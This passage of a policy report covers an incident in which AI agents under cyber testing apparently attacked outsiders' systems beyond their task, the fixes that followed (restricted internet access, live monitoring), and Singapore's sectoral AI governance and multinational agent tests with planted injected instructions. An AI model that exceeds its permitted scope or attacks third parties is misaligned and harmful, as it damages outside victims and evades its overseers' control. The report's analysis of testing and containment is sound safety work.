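Other testers have had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during tests. In these cases, the models had been connected to the internet by accident and wrongly told that they were in a closed simulation. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. The UK institute is auditing its own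 past evaluations, and Anthropic's experience suggests that one quick search won't be enough.

### Repairs and investigations

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute then made with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of having it by default. Monitoring runs during each test and can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. Test designers must limit in advance what a model could do, check that the intended solution works, and assume that a capable model may exceed its task. The institute resumed most testing around 1 October.

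The pause therefore overlapped with the loss of access. Even if Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 in early September, the institute could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on it. The White House's request probably did more damage to the institute's other work on new models, such as testing their safeguards.

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI (2026) treated the model's alignment as one cause, but said that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that open internet access had been standard in the institute's cyber tests but no longer was. Each organisation would look better if the fault lay with the other's work, whether the institute's test or Anthropic's model.

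The institute also turned the failure into a simulation that tests whether other models would attempt unsanctioned attacks through software that others rely on. In it, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulation lets researchers study the behavior without involving outside parties.

In *A troubling rogue AI incident*, published in Fortune, Kahn (2026) argued that the institute deserves far more scrutiny, partly because other governments treat it as a model. He has a point, since the institute designed the test, investigated the failure and chose its own outside reviewer, METR. To its credit, it published an account a week after discovering the incident. But other institutes may be less open, and a country shouldn't rely on an institute to disclose its own failures voluntarily.

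### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

While this was happening, Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, oversees it there. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, still placed the institute in the science department on 6 August. By 25 August Kahn was describing the move as done.

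Henry de Zoete became director in the same month. He had helped conceive the institute in 2023 as an adviser to Rishi Sunak, and helped organize the Bletchley Park summit. He has also been a startup founder, an angel investor and a part-time fellow in AI policy at Oxford. He knows how to get things done in government. The institute needed that skill within weeks, when it lost access to American models.

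The institute lost its technical leader at the end of September, when Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office said she did so for personal reasons. Leung, who had helped build the institute's research team, still advises it as its new vice-chair but has less time for it than before. She also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

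Kahn expects de Zoete to have more influence than his predecessors, partly because of the move. Later events fit this prediction. Burnham has consulted the institute, set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and found the institute more money. Being close to the prime minister may also have helped restore access. Burnham met President Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, but there is no public evidence that he raised the matter then or that he later secured the reversal.

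The move also makes the institute more dependent on one person's priorities. A prime minister who wants American investment, or a favor from Washington, has reasons to dislike an embarrassing finding about an American model. Narayan's tribute to Leung thanked her both for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, which shows how closely the British government mixes AI safety with attracting investment. The next prime minister could also move the institute again within a few weeks, as this one did.

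So far, there is more evidence of influence than of interference. Since the move, the institute has published an unflattering result about OpenAI (four days after Politico's story) and a detailed account of its own failure. Neither embarrassed Burnham, though, and publishing a finding that contradicted one of his policies would be a harder test.

### Three proposed remedies

The most direct remedy for the loss of access is a legal right to test models. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the institute has no such power and would need legislation to get it. A law would make the institute less dependent on personal relationships and put every developer under the same terms. Developers could also no longer soften a report by threatening to withdraw.

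But a British law would have done little in September. Mythos 5.1 was an American model, available only to American organizations, and a company facing conflicting demands from a British statute and the White House would probably obey the White House. Parliament's main power over developers is control of access to the British market. Parliament could require them to let the institute test any model sold in the UK, but they could respond by selling it there later or not at all. The law would bind London-based Google DeepMind more tightly than its American rivals. It would also have to define access. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice.

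A narrower right would be easier to enforce. Once a model is on sale in Britain, the institute could be entitled to a version without the safeguards and some information about how the developer trained it. This would not replace pre-deployment testing, but it would give the institute more than it can get from an ordinary paid account.

Another remedy is for the institute to do more work that doesn't need early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest research on how to verify claims about AI systems and trace what agents do. The institute would partner with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research. They think the institute could be an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. The White House can't interrupt this kind of work, and the institute already does a lot of it. In 2026 it tested open-weight models, released free tools for evaluators and studied the safeguards of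 biological AI models.

Studying released models can't replace early warning about new ones. Universities and nonprofits can also study released models, so the institute risks losing what makes it unusual. I expect some of its specialists would leave if they no longer saw the newest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to support a domestic AI assurance industry, which would provide testing and documentation as evidence that AI systems work as claimed. The institute would keep developing its Inspect software as a common standard and help write the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify testing companies that meet them. Hospitals and power companies could hire these certified testers, so the institute would not have to examine thousands of applications itself.

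The economic case for an assurance industry rests on an optimistic forecast. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the industry adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and cite a government estimate of nearly £20 billion by 2030 with the right interventions, almost a twentyfold increase. Testers also have a reason to please the companies that pay them, so certification would need regular checks of their work. Like the institute, private testers need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model. An assurance industry would make everyday AI products safer, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1.

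Britain's best course is probably to keep the voluntary agreements, add the narrow legal right, and expand the work that no foreign government can stop. Supporting assurance companies is also worthwhile, but another public body could do much of that without taking time from the institute's technical staff.

### What to settle before the first test

A new institute should block internet access by default and open only the connections that a test requires. The UK institute gave its agents open access so that they could download tools. Staff can often install those tools beforehand, though a closed test may understate what a real attacker could do. If a test needs the internet, someone who can stop it should watch it for as long as it runs, including at weekends. The prompt should state what is off limits, but the network must enforce those limits even if the model ignores them. The new institute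 should review these precautions with each new generation of models. The Australian government has published guidance on the subject, *Securing AI testing environments*.

It also needs a written incident plan that names who contacts the people affected, the national cyber agency and the developer, and sets a deadline for each. The UK institute took a week from discovery to publication, which is a reasonable target for a first public account. Access agreements should let developers correct errors in such an account but not block it. The government should decide in advance who pays if an agent damages someone's systems, since the victim may well be in another country.

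An institute should have an outside reviewer in place before anything goes wrong. A week after discovering its incident, the UK institute was still working out the scope of METR's review. A reviewer needs the complete logs, the right to publish, and funding that neither the institute nor a developer controls. A national audit office could check whether staff followed the rules, but it would probably need a technical partner to determine what the agents had done.

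## How Singapore divides the work between its institute and sector regulators

Singapore's institute mainly tests how AI behaves in different languages and how agents handle routine tasks. It can do much of this on models that are already on the market, so losing early access to American models, as the UK institute did in 2026, would barely have affected its work.

The institute is also a smaller part of its country's system of AI governance. Singapore has no general AI law and no single AI regulator, according to *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's guide to AI rules around the world. Regulators such as the central bank supervise AI in their own fields, mostly with powers they already had, and the institute has no authority over them.

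### Who does what

IMDA, the digital agency, leads on policy and international work. It publishes voluntary frameworks for companies, the newest of which covers AI agents. It also organizes a research conference, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The first meeting, in April 2025, produced a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the May 2026 meeting drew more than 100 scientists, researchers and AI laboratories from 13 countries.

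The Digital Trust Centre, which serves as the Singapore AI Safety Institute, does the technical research. Its work covers testing methods, the safe design and use of models, the risks of AI-generated content, and evidence for policy, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*. The institute also studies how AI affects the people who use it, including emotional dependency and "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine. It runs some tests jointly with other countries' institutes.

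IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the center through a S$50 million grant that started on 1 October 2022, almost 20 months before the center became the institute. The grant also pays for the center's other research. In total it is worth a little under £30 million, about half of what the UK institute gets in one year. Singapore's institute costs less than the UK's largely because it does a different and narrower job.

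The table shows how the work is divided, and how little of it comes with the power to compel anyone.

| Body | Main work on AI | What it can require of a company |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Policy, international work, voluntary frameworks | Very little that is specific to AI |
| Digital Trust Centre | Research and testing, as the institute | Nothing |
| AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit under IMDA | Testing tools, trials of applications, accreditation of testers | Nothing, except from those who join its programs |
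| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Supervision of banks, insurers and other financial institutions | Sound management of risks, including those from AI |
| Health Sciences Authority (HSA) | Regulation of medical devices, including software | Licences for makers and registration of devices |
| Personal Data Protection Commission | Enforcement of data protection law | Compliance, on pain of a fine |

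In the August 2026 article *Assurance as Infrastructure*, Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, describes Singapore's system as three layers. The bottom layer is existing law on matters such as personal data, cybersecurity and online safety, which the authorities actively enforce. The middle layer consists of narrow laws that Parliament passes when existing law doesn't cover a new harm. The top layer is AI assurance. Lim's central idea is that a country has less need of a comprehensive AI law if companies can demonstrate that their AI is safe.

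The institute works mostly on the top layer. The demands on banks and hospitals come from elsewhere.

### What the central bank asks of a bank

MAS is Singapore's central bank and financial regulator. It consulted on AI risk-management guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

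Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's four main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear lines of responsibility, manage those risks from a system's development to its retirement, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all of this in proportion to the risk.

The November draft shows what this could mean in practice. The details below come from Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, which summarizes the draft. MAS may have changed some of them, but the final guidelines cover the same four areas.

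Suppose a bank buys a language model from an outside supplier and builds a tool that recommends which small businesses should get loans. The bank first has to know that the tool exists, and it may not, because a single department can start using an AI product without telling anyone. The draft asked institutions to make specific people responsible for identifying AI across the business and to keep an up-to-date inventory of it. Tools that only follow predefined rules, such as a simple mortgage calculator, did not count as AI.

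Next, the bank rates how much the tool matters, using at least three criteria: impact, complexity and reliance. The loan tool scores high on impact, since a refusal can close a business, and high on complexity, since nobody can fully trace how a language model reaches a recommendation. Its reliance score depends on how loan officers actually use it, even if the official procedure is different. Reliance is moderate if they make their own decision and treat the tool as a second opinion, and high if they approve whatever it recommends.

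The bank makes this assessment twice, once for the risk before any controls and once for the risk that remains after them. A tool that summarizes internal meetings would score low even before controls and need much lighter ones.

The draft listed 12 areas of control that span the life of a system. The table applies some of them to the loan tool, using illustrative examples that do not come from MAS.

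| Area of control | What the bank might do |
|---|---|
| Data management | Check that its old loan records resemble the businesses that apply now |
| Fairness | Define a fair outcome, then compare refusal rates between groups of applicants |
| Transparency and explainability | Make sure an officer can give a refused applicant the real reasons |
| Human oversight | Let officers overrule the tool, and count how often they do |
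| Review before deployment | Have people who did not build the tool examine it |
| Monitoring | Watch for a rise in bad loans or in unexplained refusals |
| Change management | Test the tool again whenever the supplier updates the model |

Financial institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if a third party developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This gives a sector regulator some influence over foreign developers. MAS can't easily supervise a laboratory in San Francisco, but the banks it supervises have a reason to demand evidence from the laboratory or to buy from someone else.

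The influence is limited. Even the UK institute does not learn how developers train their models, and an ordinary bank has less to offer them. The bank will usually have to test its own tool thoroughly without seeing inside the model. This is enough for many harms. For example, the bank can discover that its loan tool refuses too many restaurants without knowing what data went into the model.

### Guidelines with a two-year runway

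The MAS guidelines are supervisory expectations, not legislation, so ignoring one is not an offence. But MAS can count it against a bank when assessing the bank's risks. This gives a bank that depends on its regulator's goodwill a strong reason to comply, which it would not have if the same guidelines came from an agency without power over banks.

Institutions also have plenty of time to prepare. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that they should meet the first set of expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. The first set covers oversight and risk-management systems, including the inventory. The second covers controls over the life of a system and the skills and technology to apply them. So the bank in the example should have a list of its AI tools by October 2027 but has until October 2028 to meet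 the expectations on fairness and testing.

That will be almost three years after the consultation began, a long time in a field where leading models go out of date in months. The order makes sense, because a bank needs an inventory before it can decide what to test, but the pace is harder to defend for a large bank that already uses AI to make important decisions. Banks' other duties continue to apply, and MAS has had broader principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency since 2018. But in the meantime, a customer turned down by a badly tested tool gets less protection than the guidelines are supposed to provide.

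MAS has tried to make early compliance easier. In March 2026, before the guidelines were final, it published a risk-management toolkit developed with 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners, as reported in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Working with industry makes it more likely that banks can follow the advice, but it also gives the firms MAS supervises a large role in defining good practice. The "strong support" for a proportionate approach that Tan reports from the consultation is weak evidence that the approach is strict enough, because companies seldom object to flexibility.

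MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance on AI agents would be useful. An institution that lets an agent move money before then will have to work out for itself how general expectations about human oversight apply to a system that takes hundreds of steps without approval.

### A trial for hospital software

HSA, by contrast, already had binding rules. The Health Products Act requires companies to register medical devices that contain AI before anyone uses them, and manufacturers normally need a licence. HSA recently relaxed these rules for a limited group.

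It does this through a regulatory sandbox, which here means a trial under lighter rules, not an isolated computer in which evaluators run AI agents. According to HSA's published proposal, the purpose is to learn whether public healthcare can use AI effectively and safely. The consultation ran from 19 May to 19 June 2025 (Baker McKenzie, 2025), and the exemption took effect in February 2026.

Software had to meet five conditions under the proposal, as listed in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *HSA consults on proposed exemption from manufacturer’s licensing and product registration requirements*:

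- Its developer is a public hospital or hospital group, the health ministry's transformation office, or Synapxe, the public health system's technology agency.
- It belongs to one of the two lowest risk classes, A (low) or B (moderately low).
- A clinician in a public healthcare institution, with the rank of consultant or higher, supervises its development.
- Only public healthcare providers use it, and only in-house.
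- HSA receives notice when it goes into use.

The final order also requires senior clinical governance leaders to endorse the software internally before deployment, according to a summary by Legal Wires. Lim adds that developers must formally confirm that they follow set procedures for building software and correcting faults.

If a program that estimates which patients are likely to fall on the ward belonged in class B, a public hospital that wrote it would normally need a manufacturer's licence and product registration. Under the exemption, the hospital instead needs a consultant to supervise the work, approval from its own leaders and a notice to HSA. Other public hospitals can then use the program. A start-up that wrote the same program would have to take the normal route, as would the hospital if it wanted to supply private clinics.

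The patient loses an outside check before the software goes into use, but a senior doctor answers for the program, the possible harm is fairly small, and HSA knows which programs are in use. That tradeoff is reasonable for software of this kind but would be a poor one for a program that decides who gets emergency surgery, so the limit on risk classes is probably the most important condition.

Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether the trial was too loose or too narrow. HSA's *Response to feedback from public consultation on the proposed exemption* records that some wanted more international standards, more cybersecurity requirements and eventual registration of the exempted software. Others wanted HSA to admit private hospitals and software companies, or to let health professionals other than doctors supervise development. HSA replied that the trial balanced oversight and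 innovation.

The private developers have a point about fairness, since their software may be no riskier than a public hospital's. But HSA can gather evidence from a few public institutions much more easily than from an open market. The health ministry oversees both HSA and the public hospitals whose software HSA exempts, a conflict of interest that neither group's suggestions would remove. Published figures on how many programs hospitals used, how often the programs failed and whether patients were harmed would help outsiders judge the trial.

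Hospitals that buy or build AI also have voluntary guidance from the health ministry and HSA. The two agencies revised it in March 2026, adding a toolkit for deployers and more advice on validation, generative AI and model drift, according to slides from HSA (2026). Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs when patients, equipment or medical practice change after a model is trained. Tests before release can't catch it because those changes haven't happened yet.

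### Testing an application

The US and UK institutes mostly test models, but a bank or a hospital uses an application, which combines a model with the instructions it gets, the documents it can search, the filters on its answers and the tools it can operate. One company's application can therefore be dangerous even if another company's application, built on the same model, is safe.

IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* describes a model that was analyzing a medical report and took "collateral" in "collateral ligament" to mean a financial asset. Everything it concluded after that was wrong. The same model might well answer an exam question about knee ligaments correctly, so the hospital would have learned very little about this failure from a high score on a science benchmark.

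Singapore has built two free tools for such work. AI Verify, the older one, is a framework and toolkit that helps companies check their systems against principles such as fairness, robustness and transparency. Companies run standardized tests and get a record they can show to customers or regulators. IMDA has mapped AI Verify to NIST's risk framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, so a company can reuse some of its evidence for all three.

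Project Moonshot is an open-source tool for testing applications built on large language models. It combines benchmarks with automated red-teaming. The institute uses it in its own tests of agents in several languages.

Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the AI institute at the National University of Singapore, told IMDA that models are trained unevenly across languages and that users can get past safeguards by mixing languages in a single prompt. Cultural differences are a separate problem, because a request to criticize the monarchy is ordinary in one country and offensive in another, even if the model understands it perfectly in both.

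Many companies test for gaps in cultural knowledge and weaknesses in particular languages at the same time, and get misleading results. Lam Kwok Yan, who heads the Digital Trust Centre, recommends testing cultural acceptability first, in a language the testers know well, and the other languages afterwards. If a chatbot answers a question about religion offensively in Malay, the testers need to know whether it would have given the same answer in English. If so, it lacks cultural knowledge; otherwise, its Malay or its Malay safeguards are weak, which requires a different fix.

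The main obstacle is a shortage of data. Kankanhalli said that creating test questions that cover attacks and cultural differences takes a lot of time. A public center can usefully do this work, because every company needs the questions but none wants to pay for its competitors' tests.

Free tools don't help a company that doesn't know what to test for. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn what to test in real applications and how to test it. The pilot paired companies that already used generative AI with specialist testing firms, and it continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. IMDA turned lessons from the pilot into a starter kit, published in 2026, for testing applications built on language models.

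The program tested 30 applications from 14 sectors between February 2025 and May 2026, according to Roy Choudhury. They included AI agents, and one of the risks tested was prompt injection, the kind of attack used in the US center's hijacking tests. Two applications a month is a good rate for learning about methods, since each test requires specialists to understand an unfamiliar business, but it is far too slow to serve as a check on the market. Companies that volunteer are also likely to be more careful than those that don't.

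### A science tutor, from risk to result

One application IMDA has described is an AI tutor for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. IMDA worked with the Singapore University of Technology and Design and Amazon Web Services to test the tutor using Moonshot.

The risk was that the tutor would answer questions outside its subject. A student who trusts a mathematics tutor may ask it about chemistry. If it invents an answer, the student probably won't notice, since people ask tutors about things they don't know.

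The test found "out-of-domain hallucinations", meaning that the mathematics tutor made things up when asked about other subjects. This finding is useful because the tutor's makers might never have thought to ask it about anything but mathematics.

IMDA did not publish the metric or the score, or say how many questions the testers asked, how often the tutor failed, or whether anyone fixed it. The finding shows that the problem exists, but a school could not use it to decide whether to buy the tutor.

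A made-up example shows what the missing step involves. Suppose testers ask a mathematics tutor 200 chemistry questions. It declines 120, answers 50 correctly and answers 30 falsely. The obvious metric is the share of false answers:

false answers ÷ out-of-domain questions = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

But if the makers want the tutor to stick to mathematics, the 50 correct answers are failures too, and the rate is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%. The testers have to choose between these definitions before the test, or they will be tempted to pick the one that gives the nicer number. They should also report the uncertainty, because with 200 questions, a measured rate of 15% is consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 21%.

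The testers should also count how many mathematics questions the tutor wrongly declines, because a tutor that refuses every question would score a perfect 0% on the first metric. Suppose the makers then tell the tutor to decline all questions about other subjects, and false answers fall to 2% while wrongly declined mathematics questions rise from 1% to 12%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the school wants. The testers should also try new questions on the repaired tutor, since its makers may have fixed only its answers to the questions they saw.

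Application testing is a realistic first job for a small institute. It mainly requires someone who knows the subject and will patiently read the answers to a few hundred good questions. Little of it requires a supercomputer or access to the model's inner workings.

However, Lee Gang, whose company ELGO AI provides AI services and has worked with IMDA on a Moonshot test, told IMDA that most providers "just develop and launch" and that perhaps one in ten asks how to evaluate a system properly. This is one businessman's guess, and his company benefits from interest in testing, but it is plausible that a voluntary tool mostly reaches companies that already want to use it.

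### Accrediting the testers

Companies that want an outside test have trouble finding a competent tester. Technical testers are in short supply, and there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, according to a page by EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency. Companies that need to hire a tester probably also lack the expertise to judge the tester's skill.

On 18 May 2026 the minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which Singapore described as the first of its kind in Asia. The AI Verify Foundation planned to start the programme in the third quarter, assessing private testing firms and publishing a list of those it accredited. Accredited firms would get recognition for their technical skill and a chance to meet customers, and their customers would get more credible test results.

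The accreditation covers the firm that tests an application, not the application itself. A product isn't safe just because an accredited firm tested it, since the firm may have reported that the product is bad. Companies will probably blur this difference in their advertising.

Much depends on how hard accreditation is to get. In May the foundation promised a "meaningful and practical bar", but that phrase is too vague to show how strict the bar will be. One demanding method would be to give every applicant the same application to test, with a set of planted faults, and count how many each one finds. This is harder to fake than a description of procedures, and the foundation could repeat it each year with new faults.

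The foundation also wants both a large supply of testers and good ones, and these aims may conflict. If only three firms met a strict standard, the foundation would come under pressure to lower it. The firms also have to please the companies that hire them, a problem the proposed British assurance industry would share. To keep standards up, the foundation could re-examine a sample of each firm's finished tests and publicly remove firms that missed obvious faults.

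No general rule requires companies to hire an accredited tester, but Lim expects that such voluntary practices could become requirements in effect. A government department may ask for a test report before it buys software, and an insurer may ask for one before it covers the risk. The draft MAS guidelines called for an independent review before deployment, and a bank could use an accredited firm for part of it. Regulators can also see which tests prove useful before making any compulsory. The drawback is that companies that sell only to consumers may never be asked for a report.

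### Harms without an owner in Singapore

The approach works best when a harm arises where someone uses a system. Lim argues that most AI harms arise this way, in a bank, clinic or workplace where a regulator can see the harm and judge how serious it is. The loan tool and the fall-prediction program both fit his argument. MAS knows what an unfair refusal looks like, and HSA knows how to weigh a missed fall against a false alarm. An AI regulator that covered every sector would have to learn banking and medicine before it could make these judgments.

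Lim concedes that the approach is much weaker against two other dangers: failures in an underlying model, and attacks from outside the country.

Anyone can download Kimi K3, the Chinese model that completed a simulated attack on a company network. Suppose a criminal abroad uses it against a small shipping agent in Singapore. The agent isn't a bank or a hospital, and neither it nor anyone else in Singapore uses the model. No regulator can ask for an inventory entry, a test report or a responsible manager, because the only person responsible is the criminal.

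Lim says such cases fall to cyber and security agencies or to future legislation. The financial sector has partly filled the gap for itself. In July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a taskforce on the cyber and technology risks of frontier AI, part of a wider set of warnings covered in CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026). Banks can share what they learn about attacks and strengthen their defenses together. The shipping agent has no such taskforce, though its defenses are probably weaker than any bank's.

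A fault in a shared model is harder to notice. Suppose ten banks each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten banks are hit in the same year is practically zero. If they all use the same model, it is 1%. Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so its assessment may look the same even though the danger to the financial system is much greater when the banks share a model.

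MAS could find this out by comparing the banks' inventories, which is a good reason to have them. But if a hospital group, a port and a bank all depend on the same model, each regulator sees only its own sector's use of it. Someone still has to combine the regulators' information and study the model itself.

Singapore relies largely on what other countries' institutes find, and are willing to share, about whether a model can break into a network. Its own institute looks like the natural body for this work, but has published mostly on languages, agents and effects on society. Singapore is aware of the problem. According to Roy Choudhury, the planned revision of the Singapore Consensus adds society's resilience to AI failures and misuse as a fourth research area, along with stronger safeguards for open-weight models. This research agenda can lead to defenses but does not itself provide them.

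Singapore has some power over foreign companies that operate there. According to Lim, the authorities ordered Meta in September 2025 to act against impersonation scams under the Online Criminal Harms Act, and by early 2026 they had issued three more directives, to Meta, Apple and Google. Singapore can also require designated providers of cloud services and other basic digital infrastructure to meet standards and report incidents, wherever they host the service. These powers work because the companies want to do business in Singapore, so they don't help against a person who has downloaded a model.

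### Would a general AI law do better?

The case for a general law is strongest for applications that fall between regulators. The science tutor, for example, is neither a financial service nor a medical device, and the partners tested it voluntarily. A general law could require a basic test of every application that significantly affects people, whatever its sector. It could also define AI, which Singapore's legislation doesn't do, and give injured people one place to complain.

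Such a law would do less about the two dangers that Lim identifies. It could require developers to supply safety evidence before they sell a model in Singapore, but Lim doubts that a small, open economy's statutes can change how companies build frontier models. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model will ignore a general law as readily as a sectoral one. Better cyber defenses and early warning of what new models can do would probably protect the shipping agent more than either kind of law.

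A general law also has drawbacks. Parliament would have to write definitions that fit a loan tool, an AI tutor and a hospital program, and revise them as the technology changes. Companies in supervised sectors could face two regulators with different demands. These drawbacks matter a lot to Singapore, whose government sees AI as a way to raise productivity and attract international firms.

The sectoral approach is a sensible choice for Singapore, but it leaves a gap at the model level and smaller ones between sectors. The government hasn't ruled out a general law and, according to Lim, is still monitoring whether it needs one.

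### What the approach depends on

Singapore could leave AI to its sector regulators because they were already good at their jobs. On 10 March 2026 the health minister announced that HSA had become the first national authority to reach the World Health Organization's highest level for regulating medical devices (*Singapore revises healthcare AI guidelines, attains WHO top rating*, The Straits Times). The rating covers medical devices in general, so it doesn't prove that HSA's staff can find a fault in a neural network, but an agency that can't regulate ordinary devices is unlikely to regulate AI well. Another country could easily copy the MAS guidelines, but they would achieve nothing if nobody at its central bank could read a test report.

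Regulators also have to use their powers. Lim points to penalties totalling S$1 million after a data breach at the hospital group SingHealth, and to S$27.45 million that MAS collected from nine financial institutions in July 2025 over their controls against money laundering. Neither case was about AI. The penalties show that the authorities are willing to punish well-known institutions, which gives a bank a reason to take mere guidelines seriously, but not that they would notice a biased loan tool. The first serious penalty for an AI failure will be better evidence of that.

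A third condition is a parliament that can act fast when existing law doesn't cover a harm. Singapore passed its ban on deepfakes of election candidates in about five weeks in late 2024. In 2025 it let the police restrict the bank account of anyone they have reason to believe is about to send money to a scammer. One party has held a large majority there for decades, which makes quick legislation much easier than it is under a coalition or a divided legislature. A country that needs three years to pass a law takes a greater risk by relying on existing ones, and may do better to pass a broad law in advance. Even Singapore acts faster on harms that citizens can see and complain about, such as scams and fake videos of politicians. A hidden fault in a widely used model may draw no complaints until it causes an accident.

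Singapore's flexible system also depends on public tolerance, which Lim thinks will last only while the system delivers results, such as fewer scams, fair public services and AI that creates more opportunities than it destroys. A visible failure in a hospital could end that tolerance and force Parliament to write the general law it has avoided.

Finally, other countries have to accept the test results. This matters more to Singapore than to a large country, because many of its companies sell abroad. The mapping of AI Verify to American and international frameworks saves some paperwork, but each foreign regulator or customer still decides whether a Singaporean test is good enough. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations planned to sign an agreement on the digital economy in late 2026. Lim thinks the agreement could help member countries recognize each other's tests if the final text covers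 AI testing. Without such recognition, a company that sells one chatbot in five member countries may have to pay for five audits.

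## Joint tests by institutes of several countries

One country can rely on another's test results more easily if both test in the same way. An international network is working on common testing methods. It grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy signed it but are not members in their own right.

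In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The official reason was a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, above all developing test methods, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year, which probably made the word harder to keep. The narrower purpose may help the network survive changes of government, because governments that disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree on how to run a test.

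### One model, three scores

Even a simple test can give different results when different institutes run it. Before the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a public set of school mathematics problems. Singapore measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three teams then compared their code and logs. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

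Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3% in the UK to 82.7% in the US. This time the gap came from differences in method rather than a mistake. The US testers had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. A nine-point gap is larger than many of the differences between competing models, so a score means little unless the tester also publishes the settings.

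For the next exercise, in February 2025, members translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test whether chatbots' safeguards work in languages other than English. They also checked how well an AI model can do the scoring. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's scores differed from human reviewers' more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

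### Agents in nine languages

The network's largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the tests for hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

Singapore's part had 156 tasks, most of them adapted from public benchmarks. In 93 tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In 38, the request was harmless but the agent came across a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to someone else. In the other 25, the request was harmless but an agent could easily handle it badly, for example by posting a file of tweets when one of them contains a password.

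Members translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They also translated parts of the 132 simulated tools the agents could use. Singapore then used its Moonshot software to run every task once in every language on two unnamed models, a larger closed model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B).

People fluent in each language read the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions and marked it pass or fail. On an openly harmful task, an agent passed only if it refused outright. On a harmless task, it failed if it refused or couldn't use the tools, so the pass rate mixes safety with competence.

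Model A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35%, with an average of 23%. The table shows six of the nine languages.

| Language | Model A (% passed) | Model B (% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 |
| French | 51 | 35 |
| Kiswahili | 51 | 20 |
| Hindi | 48 | 26 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 |
| Korean | 40 | 20 |

Model A was safest in English, but Model B was safest in French. With 156 tasks and a single run, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so Model A's results in French, Kiswahili, Hindi and Farsi are too close to rank. The national teams report Model A's English rate as 57%, 59.5% or 60%, probably because they treated unscorable tasks differently.

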